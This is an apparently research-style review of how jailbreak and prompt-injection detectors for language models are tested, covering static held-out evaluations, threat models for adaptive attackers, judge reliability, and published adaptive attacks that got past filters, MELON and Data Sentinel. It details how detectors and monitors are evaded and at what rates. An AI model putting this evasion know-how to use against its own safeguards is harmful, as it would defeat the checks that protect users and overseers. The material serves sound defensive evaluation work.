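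| Average of all twelve | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

MTK missed almost all SAA prompts on Llama-3 despite an AUROC of 0.918. On the same model, it caught 95.2% of nanoGCG prompts, which also end in a machine-optimised suffix, so a tester who held out only nanoGCG would not have found the SAA failure. Results on one model also do not reliably predict results on another. MTK caught nearly all AutoDAN prompts on Llama-3 but only about one in nine on Mistral.

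When a detector's AUROC is high, lowering the threshold can catch the attacks it missed, if the service can tolerate the extra false alarms. But HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.090, meaning it usually scored harmless prompts higher than attacks, so no practical threshold would solve the problem.

Other detectors had similar gaps. At the 5% setting, in 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, the detector caught less than 20% of at least one sizeable family despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more on that family. This was still true of nine pairings when Tehabsim and colleagues left out SAA. At the 1% setting, MTK's average detection rate ranged from 12.5% to 36.9%, depending on the model. The perplexity filter averaged at most 17.1% but caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models. A developer could run it alongside MTK to catch SAA prompts, though together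 they would produce more false alarms than either detector alone.

### Adding examples of a missed family

When a test shows that a detector misses an attack family, an obvious fix is to give the detector examples of that family. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK, whose scoring rule makes it possible to trace the effect of the added examples.

At each layer, MTK sorts its 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt. It then averages the positions of the *k* nearest harmless references, with *k* normally set to 10. The *j*-th nearest harmless reference has *j* − 1 harmless references ahead of it and some number *m<sub>j</sub>* of harmful ones, so its position is *j* + *m<sub>j</sub>*. The average is therefore

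$$r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(j+m_j) = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

*r* is 5.5 when the ten nearest references are all harmless, and 8.5 when the three nearest are harmful and the next ten are harmless. The values of *r* across the layers form a path, which MTK compares with the paths of harmless prompts. On the three models where MTK missed most SAA prompts, those prompts had fewer harmful references ahead of their nearest harmless ones than harmless prompts did.

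Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful references with prompts shaped like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test, and reset the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. Each figure in the table is an average over three sets of references, so Mistral starts at 43.8% here rather than 100%.

| Model | SAA caught: original | SAA caught: control | SAA caught: SAA-shaped | Other eleven: original | Other eleven: control | Other eleven: SAA-shaped |
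|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3, the new references raised SAA detection from 0.2% to 100% and lowered the average for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. The control had almost no effect, so the change came from the shape of the new prompts. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell no more than it did under the control. On Mistral, the new references lowered SAA detection instead of raising it, and the average for the other families dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%.

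The 100% result on Llama-3 shows only that MTK generalises within a known attack family, because its references now include SAA-like prompts. A developer who makes this kind of repair has to retest the detector on every other family and find a new family for the next held-out test.

Random choices in the setup can also change MTK's results, without any attempt at repair. With the test prompts fixed, SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which references were randomly drawn. Tehabsim and colleagues reran the whole published setup with 50 random seeds, which determine its random choices, and every run detected less than 20% of at least one sizeable attack family. The published seeds gave the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why, but a single favourable draw can make a detector look more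 reliable than it is.

### Detecting jailbreaks without jailbreak examples

Zhang and colleagues, who presented MTK at USENIX Security 2026, argue that a detector can generalise better if it uses no jailbreak samples, because it then cannot depend on the features of known attacks. They expect a jailbreak to resemble a harmful request in some of the model's layers and a harmless one in others, as its disguise gradually suppresses the signs of harm. If every jailbreak behaves this way, a single detector should catch attack families that its developer has never seen.

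Their results support this on average. Across ten attacks, MTK's mean AUROC was between 0.923 and 0.953 on the four models, and it had the best score in 31 of 40 comparisons with seven other detectors. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports average AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98 for another detector built without attack data, for models that accept images as well as text.

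The re-test by Tehabsim and colleagues largely confirms MTK's ranking ability. MTK's average AUROC over the twelve families was between 0.912 and 0.962. At the 5% setting, it caught more than half of the attacks on average on every model, without examples of any of them. MTK therefore generalises to new attack families, which makes it more useful than a filter tied to one known disguise.

The re-test does not support the stronger claim that one strategy covers every family. The SAA results also count against the theory behind MTK, because on three models these jailbreaks had fewer harmful references nearby than harmless prompts did. Zhang and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.880 across different sources of reference data, but a mean can stay high even when detection of one family falls sharply.

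The criticism of the Dolly thresholds applies only to some of their experiments. Their main evaluation used ToxicChat for harmless prompts and set the threshold on part of the validation data. The published code omits the thresholding step, so Tehabsim and colleagues could only approximate it.

### Guard models and probes on unfamiliar prompts

Detectors that read text can also do much worse on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten published guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Many of the new prompts framed a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

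These accuracy figures cover both harmful and harmless prompts, and the proportions differ between the two sets. Nearly four in ten of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the 145 new ones were. A guard that never flagged anything would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The share of attacks each guard caught can be calculated from Young's totals. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public attacks and between 29% and 36% of the new ones, so it did get worse at detecting attacks. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught roughly a fifth of the public attacks and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so the change in proportions can explain the whole drop in its accuracy from 51.1% to 24.8%.

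Young suggests that some guard models may have been trained on the public prompts, but the test cannot confirm this. Young wrote the new prompts, and at least one resembles a question an honest employee might ask, so some of the misses are debatable.

Probes can miss even undisguised harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets, but caught 0% to 43% of the requests in two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench.

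Researchers tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When the researchers reworded them, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly, so the earlier decisions had often depended on phrasing.

Broader training data seems to help. On Llama-3.1-8B, the better of Wang and colleagues' two probes caught 42% of AdvBench. Fomin's probe, trained on every dataset in the collection except AdvBench, caught 91%. On HarmBench the improvement was smaller, from 29% to 43%. The two studies used different classifiers, which could explain part of the difference.

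David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improved detection on held-out data by appending a short instruction that asks the model to classify the user's prompt, then reading the model's activations at the end of that instruction. This raised average AUROC by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as naming the real categories. Results varied with the dataset and the instruction. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC on HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91, but an instruction that only told the model to read the message carefully lowered AUROC on another dataset from 0.83 to 0.63.

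General-purpose models can also be prompted to act as judges. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that they consistently outperformed specialised commercial filters. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) qualified this finding. It tested 33 systems, using new prompts that covered 13 jailbreak techniques. The general models had higher median detection on three of four jailbreak datasets and a lower median false-positive rate, but the closed general models cost ten to a hundred times as much to run as the specialised filters. Specialised filters did as well as the general models on undisguised harmful content, and two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection. The jailbreak techniques were already known, and developers may have trained on them, so the jailbreak result is better evidence about new prompts than about new attack families.

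The advantage of a general model also depends on the attack. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7% of jailbreaks written as stories, about half the share their chosen probe missed. On jailbreaks built with publicly known techniques, Gemini missed 8.7%, compared with 2.4% for the probe.

### Limits of the evidence

Tehabsim and colleagues used four models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. Current models are far more capable, and their activations might represent a user's intent more clearly. But size alone may not improve detection. In tests by Wang and colleagues, probes on a 70-billion-weight Llama model caught fewer unfamiliar harmful requests than probes on the 8-billion-weight version.

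The detection rates also cover all attack prompts, including those that would have failed. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. Some of the prompts that the detectors missed would therefore have been of little use to the attacker.

The attacks in these tests are also static. An attacker who adapts to the detector might evade it more often, so a low detection rate is stronger evidence that the detector fails than a high rate is that it works.

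## Designing a test by an attacker who knows the detector

To measure adaptive robustness, the tester must act as an attacker who has studied the detector. The tester must decide what this attacker knows, what they can observe, what resources they have, and what counts as a successful attack. The same detector can look nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on these choices.

### Why assume that the attacker knows the design

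In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key, because an army can change a key more easily than a system its soldiers have learned. Nasr and colleagues apply this idea, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, to language models. They assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence and not the attacker's limitations.

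The principle suits detectors well because their designs are hard to keep secret. Developers publish their methods, release weights and lose staff to competitors, and an outsider can learn a good deal by sending prompts and noting which ones the filter blocks. A developer may also never find out that a secret has leaked. Secrecy helps a little. Against one prompt-injection defence that relied on a hidden instruction, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the design and 95% with it.

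A detector's weights are the closest thing it has to a cipher key, since a developer can keep them private and change them by retraining. They protect less than a key does, because an attacker can train a substitute. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of a defended image classifier on different data and built attacks using only one of them. On handwritten digits, 90% of these attacks also fooled the other copy. This rose to 98% when they allowed 15% more change to the images.

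Most real attackers will know less about the detector than the attacker in this test, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. A tester who also wants a forecast can run a second attack designed without knowledge of the detector.

### What happened with image classifiers

Research on image classifiers shows that developers can overrate their defences by testing them only against weak attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of altered images against three attackers. One did not know that a detector existed, one knew how the defender had trained it but did not have the trained detector, and one had full access to the detector. On handwritten digits, one detector caught 98.5% of the uninformed attacker's images, but the fully informed attacker beat it every time while altering the images only about 10% more.

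Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack on a detector that added randomness to the network still had 60% of its images caught. They traced the problem to how they had combined two goals, fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, into one number to optimise. A revised attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked moderately robust.

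A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference, each said to withstand a fully informed attacker. Standard attacks on images follow the gradient, which shows how small changes to an image would affect the classifier's output. Seven of the nine defences stopped these attacks by making the gradient useless, but images that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues found other ways to reach those images, defeating six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

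Developers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then broke all thirteen recent defences they tested, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test by their own developers. Many developers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the developers had tried, and needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one has to fit its target.

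The researchers chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate what share of all defences would fail. But they did not drop any defence after seeing the results. Text detectors are harder to test, because gradient attacks are fast and reliable on images but, according to Nasr and colleagues, still unreliable on text. A failed attack on a text detector is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on an image classifier.

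### What the attacker knows and observes

Athalye and colleagues say a threat model should specify whether the attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the training method, the training data and any random choices made at run time, and whether the attacker can send queries. They argue that a convincing threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training method and the ability to send queries. It can withhold the weights if the developer actually keeps them secret.

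The threat model also has to specify what feedback the attacker gets after each attempt. An attacker with access to the detector's internals can calculate which changes to a prompt would lower the detector's score. Anyone can do this if the detector's weights are public. Outsiders don't have this access to a private detector, but it is still worth testing with it because the tester has only a few weeks, while outsiders together have years, and the extra access partly makes up for the difference.

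An attacker who sees only the detector's scores can still tell whether a failed attempt came close to passing, which makes the search for a successful attack much faster. Few services show users a score, but a developer can give outside testers the scores without sharing the weights. The search that Nasr and colleagues ran against commercial and open filters used both the score and the decision.

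An attacker who learns only whether the system blocked the prompt is the most realistic model of an ordinary customer. The tester should decide whether this attacker can tell a block by the filter from a refusal by the model. If the service displays a different message for each, the attacker can see which of the two they still have to get past. Success rates in this setting depend heavily on the number of attempts, so a low rate is hard to interpret without that number.

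Testing at more than one level of access also checks the test itself. An attacker can ignore extra information, so having it should never lead to a worse result. Athalye and colleagues take a worse result as a sign that the better-informed attack was badly built. The test of MTK on Vicuna fails this check, because MTK caught most of the attacks optimised against it but almost none from a published suffix family. Even allowing for the different thresholds in the two tests, the adaptive test was probably too weak.

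### What the attacker can spend

Nasr and colleagues put no artificial limit on computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all rather than how long it lasts. They consider a defence insecure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that if two defences fail equally often, but one takes a second to attack and the other takes ten, the slower one is no more robust.

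Limiting an attack's computation can also hide a defence's complete failure. The developers of one randomised image defence tested it with attacks on a small sample of its random settings, and dismissed a fuller attack as computationally impossible. Their strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues carried out the fuller attack and reduced the accuracy to zero.

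The threshold for a small query budget is different for text. One standard suffix attack uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a single 20-token suffix. A limit of a few hundred queries would therefore stop this attack near its first step.

The developer of a deployed filter does have a reason to care how many resources an attack takes, since a demanding attack will deter some people. This calls for a separate measurement, in which the tester can record the resources used for each success and report success rates at several budgets, without treating the largest budget as the attacker's limit.

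The budget should also include human attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a subset of the cases, the participants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search. The researchers recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system. A small team can start by attacking its own filter by hand, because the people who built it often know best where it is weak.

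### A goal that includes both the detector and the model

An attacker has to evade the detector and get the model to comply, so automated attacks usually optimize a weighted sum of the two objectives.

Zhang and colleagues tried several weights against each detector and reported the result for the one with the highest success against the model. A real attacker would choose the weight with the highest success against the model and the detector together, so their figures for joint success could be too low.

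JBShield shows how much the attacker's optimisation goal matters. It reads a model's activations and flags a prompt only if two signals, one for harmful content and one for jailbreak technique, are both above their thresholds. Its developers reported that adaptive attacks on Llama-3-8B never succeeded. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, note that the developers did not describe their attack in detail or publish its code. They ran new attacks in which the attacker had full knowledge of both the model and the detector, using the same kind of optimiser with three different goals.

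An attack succeeds if JBShield does not flag the prompt and an automatic judge labels the answer unsafe. The reported success rates are shares of the requests for which the optimiser produced a candidate prompt. In the table, they are recalculated as shares of all 100 requests in each run.

| Goal of the attack | Settings tried | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the model's refusal | 5 | 1 to 6 |
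| Lower the detector's signals | 6 | 0 to 47 |
| Both together | 5 | 37 to 47 |

JBShield flagged at least 92% of the prompts that attacked only the model's refusal, so a tester who used only those prompts would have concluded that it works well. When prompts attacked only the detector, the results depended almost entirely on the setting. In one setting, every prompt passed the detector, but the model helped with none of them. A tester who measured only detection would have recorded this as a total failure of the detector.

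Derya and Sunar describe the combined attack as the strongest, with 53.4% success against 50.0% for the best attack on the detector alone, but over all 100 requests, each attack succeeded 47 times. The advantage of the combined goal is that it worked in every setting, so a tester who uses it is much less likely to miss the weakness through an unlucky choice.

Recalibrating JBShield did not help. Derya and Sunar tried five sizes of calibration set, and between 44% and 64% of the candidate prompts still succeeded. In the most effective setting, successes fell from 47 to 27 when JBShield's second component, which adjusts the model's activations to restore its refusals, was active.

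Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It takes readings at three layers and five token positions, and flags prompts whose readings fit neither harmless requests nor plainly harmful ones. With its threshold set for 5% false positives, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the combined attack on JBShield. But those prompts weren't designed to evade RTV, so this was a static test. When the attacker had full knowledge of RTV, the best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many optimisation steps.

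This is a large improvement, but the evidence is narrow. The people who built RTV also ran the attack, and they used only one model, with 8 billion weights. Most attempts reached the 600-step limit without succeeding. The successful ones took only 181 steps on average, which suggests that running the same attack for longer would not produce many more successes.

Derya and Sunar adapted only suffix attacks, and a different kind of attack might do better. RTV missed 42% of 50 prompts from PAIR, a published method in which another model writes fluent jailbreaks. That figure counts prompts that passed the detector, whether or not they obtained help, so it is not comparable with the 7%. Still, it suggests that the next adaptive test should start from fluent prompts.

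### When to stop

Each attack needs a rule for when it has succeeded. In the JBShield tests, attacks on the detector alone stopped as soon as JBShield no longer flagged the prompt. In the setting where the attack obtained no help from the model, this happened within a few steps, long before the optimiser could have found anything useful. The combined attack continued until the model also stopped refusing. Even that rule was too loose, because an attacker who wanted the help would have continued until the model gave it. In the most effective setting, 88 prompts passed JBShield, but 41 of them did not produce an answer that the judge labelled unsafe.

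It is harder to decide when to stop attacking a detector that has not failed. No number of failed attacks proves that a detector is robust. Nasr and colleagues say that, to support a claim of robustness, evaluators should have tried as hard as possible to break the defence and failed. The tester therefore needs evidence that the attack was a serious attempt.

Athalye and colleagues describe several checks for image attacks. If an attacker may change an image without limit, the attack should always succeed. Allowing larger changes should raise the success rate, and random guessing should not find successes that the optimiser misses. They applied the first check to a detector whose developers had reported 0% success for their own tailored attack. That attack could change the image without limit, so 0% meant that the optimiser was stuck. A stronger attack, which ignored the detector, got past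 it.

Similar checks are possible for text, although it has no measure of distance. The attack should work on the model with the detector switched off, and also with the detector's threshold set so high that it flags very little. If the attack fails either check, its failure against the real system is not evidence that the detector works. The tester should also plot success against the number of attempts, since a curve still rising at the end means that the budget ran out before the success rate levelled off.

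If the developer changes the detector after the test, the process has to start again. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on unseen test data, because the developer must settle the design before either one begins. If the developer patches the detector and reruns the old attack, that attack is now static, since it was designed against the earlier version.

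### How to score the result

With several attacks, the tester should count a request as broken if any of them succeeds on it. Averaging each attack separately and reporting the best one understates the danger. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 requests and no request falls to both. Each has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who tries both obtains help with 60 requests. Athalye and colleagues recommend the second kind of figure. In symbols, it is

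$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} S(a,i)$$

where *N* is the number of requests, 𝒜 is the set of attacks, and *S(a,i)* is 1 if attack *a* passes the detector and obtains real help with request *i*, and 0 otherwise. A tester who is worried about universal jailbreaks should also report the best single technique, because someone who copies an attack may have only one.

The figure for each attack should come from running it against the whole system. Many studies instead measure the model and the detector separately and combine the results. Zhang and colleagues use the formula

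$$\text{joint success} = A\,(1 - T)$$

where *A* is the share of attacks that work on the model without a detector, and *T* is the detector's true-positive rate on the attacks.

This product assumes that passing the detector is unrelated to working on the model. Without that assumption, the true figure can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\,A-T)\;\le\;\text{joint success}\;\le\;\min(A,\,1-T)$$

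The table applies this to three detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested on Llama-2 with attacks adapted to each detector. HSF is a small classifier that reads the model's last layer.

| Detector | Attacks that work on the model | Attacks caught | Joint success by the formula | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 81% | 4% | 78% | 77% to 81% |
| HSF | 67% | 28% | 48% | 39% to 67% |
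| MTK | 72% | 76% | 17% | 0% to 24% |

The formula is nearly exact for HiddenDetect, because almost every attack passes. For MTK, 24% of the attacks pass, and anywhere from none to all of those could work on the model, so its 17% is much less certain. The comparison between detectors still holds, because MTK's highest possible figure is below HSF's lowest.

The product is too high if heavy disguise gets prompts past the detector but spoils the answers, and too low if fluent prompts are better than clumsy ones at both passing the detector and getting the model to comply.

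Multiplying rates from different attacks is even worse. One attack on JBShield always passed the detector but got no help from the model. Another weakened the model's refusal on nearly every request, but JBShield caught nearly all of its prompts. Multiplying the first attack's pass rate by the second's rate of weakening refusal would wrongly predict almost certain success. A tester can make the formula exact by calculating *T* only on attacks that work on the model.

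### Weak attacks and how to recognise them

Reusing a published list of jailbreak prompts is the easiest way to get a flattering result. The prompts worked on an earlier model, and the developer may have trained the detector on them. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack. Readers can recognize such a test when the report names a dataset but no procedure for producing new attacks. Testers can write new prompts to check whether the result is inflated, which is how Young found the drop in Qwen3Guard's detection rate.

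Running a general attack algorithm on a small budget has much the same problem, though it looks more rigorous. The report names a well-known algorithm but does not describe what the tester changed for this detector. It often omits how many attempts the tester made and whether the success rate was still rising when the test stopped. The algorithm was the wrong test if it failed to get past a detector that a person can get past by hand in an afternoon.

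Reusing an attack that was adapted to a different defence is a harder mistake to spot, because evaluators can truthfully call the attack adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues found this mistake repeatedly. They recommend identifying the one or two components that a complicated defence depends on and attacking those. They also warn against optimising a number that is a poor proxy for success, because even a perfect optimiser would then produce attacks that fail. This happened when the attack on JBShield targeted only the detector.

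### Automatic judges of success

However well an attack is designed, researchers still have to decide whether the answers it produces contain real help. Tests produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually leave this to another model, called a judge. Two comparisons from 2026 show that the choice of judge can change the result completely.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 330 answers from GPT-4o mini to jailbreak prompts, leaving out open refusals. They labelled an answer a success only if the model had understood the harmful request and answered it completely, and 73 answers qualified. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) later tested six judges on the same answers. The counts in the table follow from the accuracy, precision and other rates that the two studies report.

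| Judge | Tested by | Answers counted as successes | Real successes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | Huang and colleagues | 305 | 72 |
| HarmBench, prompted version | Huang and colleagues | 112 | 59 |
| JailMeter | Huang and colleagues | 74 | 69 |
| StrongREJECT | Huang and colleagues | 26 | 18 |
| Refusal keywords plus Llama Guard | Huang and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| JailbreakBench | Mu | 85 | 55 |
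| StrongREJECT | Mu | 80 | 65 |
| JADES | Mu | 77 | 67 |

The attacks appear to succeed 92% of the time with JailbreakRadar as the judge, compared with 22% by the human labels. Part of the gap comes from JailbreakRadar's looser definition of success, which includes partial and indirect help. That definition would be reasonable for some subjects, since half of a procedure for making a chemical weapon could still be dangerous. A tester has to decide whether partial help counts before choosing a judge.

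Judges can also miss successful attacks. The method based on Llama Guard, a published safety classifier, found no successes among the 330 answers, so it would make any detector look perfect. It still judged 78% of the answers correctly, because 257 really were failures. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a judge when most attacks fail.

StrongREJECT scores an answer separately for refusal, specificity and how convincing it is. It recognised about a quarter of the real successes in the first study and 89% in the second. Huang and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o mini, while Mu used an open model with its refusals removed so it would not refuse to grade harmful text. The first study's figures for StrongREJECT also appear to cover slightly fewer answers, but that cannot account for such a large difference. A report therefore needs to name the model behind its judge as well as the judge itself.

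JADES, which breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores each one, did best in Mu's comparison. It also came first on a second set of 400 answers that included refusals, but its own developers built that set, so its result on the 330 answers, which came from a competing group, is more convincing. JailMeter judged 97% of the answers correctly in its developers' test, but ranked behind JADES, StrongREJECT and HarmBench when Mu tested it with a different model.

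Even a good judge can distort the result when real successes are rare. If *p* is the true success rate, *r* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

$$\text{measured rate} = p\,r + (1-p)\,f$$

On Mu's 400 answers, JADES had the lowest value of *f*, at 5.8%. If the true success rate were 1% and JADES recognised 90% of real successes, the measured rate would be 6.6%, and about 86% of the apparent successes would be mistakes. A small difference between two strong detectors could then come entirely from the judge's errors.

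When an attack uses the judge's score as feedback, the optimiser may learn to satisfy the judge without obtaining any real help from the model. Nasr and colleagues found judges unreliable for this reason, and checked all their successful attacks by hand. Checking by hand matters most when few attacks succeed, which is also when it takes the least work. The 7% success rate against RTV, for instance, comes from a handful of answers, which one person with the right expertise could read in an hour. The tester should also read a sample of the answers that the judge marked as failures, since a judge that misses real help makes the detector look safer than it is.

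## How published detectors fared against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published adaptive tests of twelve existing defences, and they presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

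Six of the twelve defences detect attacks. Four are filters, and the other two, MELON and Data Sentinel, use a hidden test. Nasr and colleagues tested all six on prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The results therefore apply only partly to jailbreak detectors.

### Four ways of searching for an attack

Every attack in the study followed the same loop: propose an attempt, score the result, keep the most promising attempts and revise them. There were four ways of producing new attempts:

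- A gradient attack uses the model's internals to calculate which changes to the text would bring the wanted answer closer.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that score well.
- An automated search keeps a pool of past attempts and has a language model write new versions of the better ones.
- People write attacks by hand, watch what happens and try again.

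Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and they generally followed its developers' own evaluation. The success rates therefore cannot be used to rank all twelve defences against each other.

The six defences that are not detectors try to make the model resist attacks. Three change the prompt, and three train the model on examples of attacks. In the main tests, attacks succeeded against each of the six 95% to 100% of the time. One of them, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to ignore injected instructions. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while the automated search succeeded 96% of the time.

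### The four filters

The filters were Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues attacked them in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks such as handling email and calendars. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the hidden instruction, so the success rates reflect the filter and the model together.

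After each attempt, the automated search received the filter's score and decision, along with the agent's output. A separate model rated the attempt from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows the results when the agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column counts only scenarios where the search succeeded.

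| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Automated search succeeds | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

PIGuard is the clearest example of a misleading static test result. It stopped the fixed attack every time, but the search got past it in 71% of scenarios. PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced the fixed attack's success, so a static test would have been enough to show that they were weak.

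Nasr and colleagues report how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, which falls when a filter blocks harmless text, but they don't give the filters' false-positive rates. With PIGuard or Protect AI in place, the agent completed about half as many tasks as it did with no filter. The filters may have flagged much less than half of all harmless text, because one false alarm can ruin a task with many steps. If each task involved five harmless pieces of text and a single false alarm ruined it, a false-positive rate of 12% per piece would be enough to cause the whole drop from 74% to 39%.

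PIGuard therefore resisted some attacks, but with more false positives than most services would accept. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filters would still show small signs of robustness if developers tuned them to an acceptable false-positive rate. PromptGuard rarely kept the agent from completing a task, but it also stopped very few attacks.

Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got past the model and every detector when they ran several detectors at once. They give no success rates for the combinations, so the result doesn't show how much harder the attacker had to work.

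The agent's own resistance also mattered. With no filter, the search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios. The success rate was still 75% with PromptGuard, but fell to 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini at a high rate, but they did not test this.

These percentages are approximate. With only 80 scenarios, PIGuard's true rate on Gemini could be anywhere from about 60% to 80%. The figures for Protect AI also leave out some scenarios in which the filter had removed the information the attack was meant to steal. Even allowing for both problems, a filter that the search beat 90% of the time offered little protection against it.

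### Detectors that rely on a secret

MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize the material that the agent retrieved. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the material and not from the user, so MELON flags it. The method assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the second run.

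Nasr and colleagues raised the search's success against the MELON defence from 76% to 95% by giving the search full knowledge of the paper and code. Even without that knowledge, some attempts happened to trigger the harmful action only in the normal run.

When attackers knew MELON's design, the share of attacks that failed fell from 24% to 5%. Even if a developer kept the design secret, about three in four attacks would still succeed.

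Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret word and tells it to repeat the word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, Data Sentinel flags the text as containing an instruction that interfered with the task. Its developers trained it to catch attacks that adapt to it and reported almost no misses, even against optimised attacks.

The attacker had to pass Data Sentinel's check and make the protected model do a different task from the one its user had asked for. Nasr and colleagues used two tasks, judging whether a text was positive or negative and detecting spam. Their reinforcement-learning attack bypassed Data Sentinel in every case, and the redirected model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence.

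The attack on Data Sentinel did badly at first. Partway through training, the attacking model found a few attempts that partly worked, then quickly improved on them. A tester with a small budget could have stopped before that point and reported that the detector was robust.

### People compared with automated search

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest for more than 500 people, with 40 challenges covering several defences and agent models. Contestants could see the agent's reasoning and actions, and they learned whether each attack had worked, but they did not know that a defence might be in place. They still produced 69 successful attacks on MELON and at least 123 on the filters.

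In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, people succeeded in 100% and the search in 69%. This comparison favours people because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario, while the search had one run. If a single run had a 30% chance of success, ten independent runs would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

Individual people's results were much closer to the search's. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. The contest is therefore good evidence that a tester should recruit many people, but weak evidence that one skilled person does better than a program. Programs may also have gained on people since 2025, because AI agents now design attacks. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks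 with Agent Swarms*, found that these agents can break models that resist nearly all the attacks collected from human contestants.

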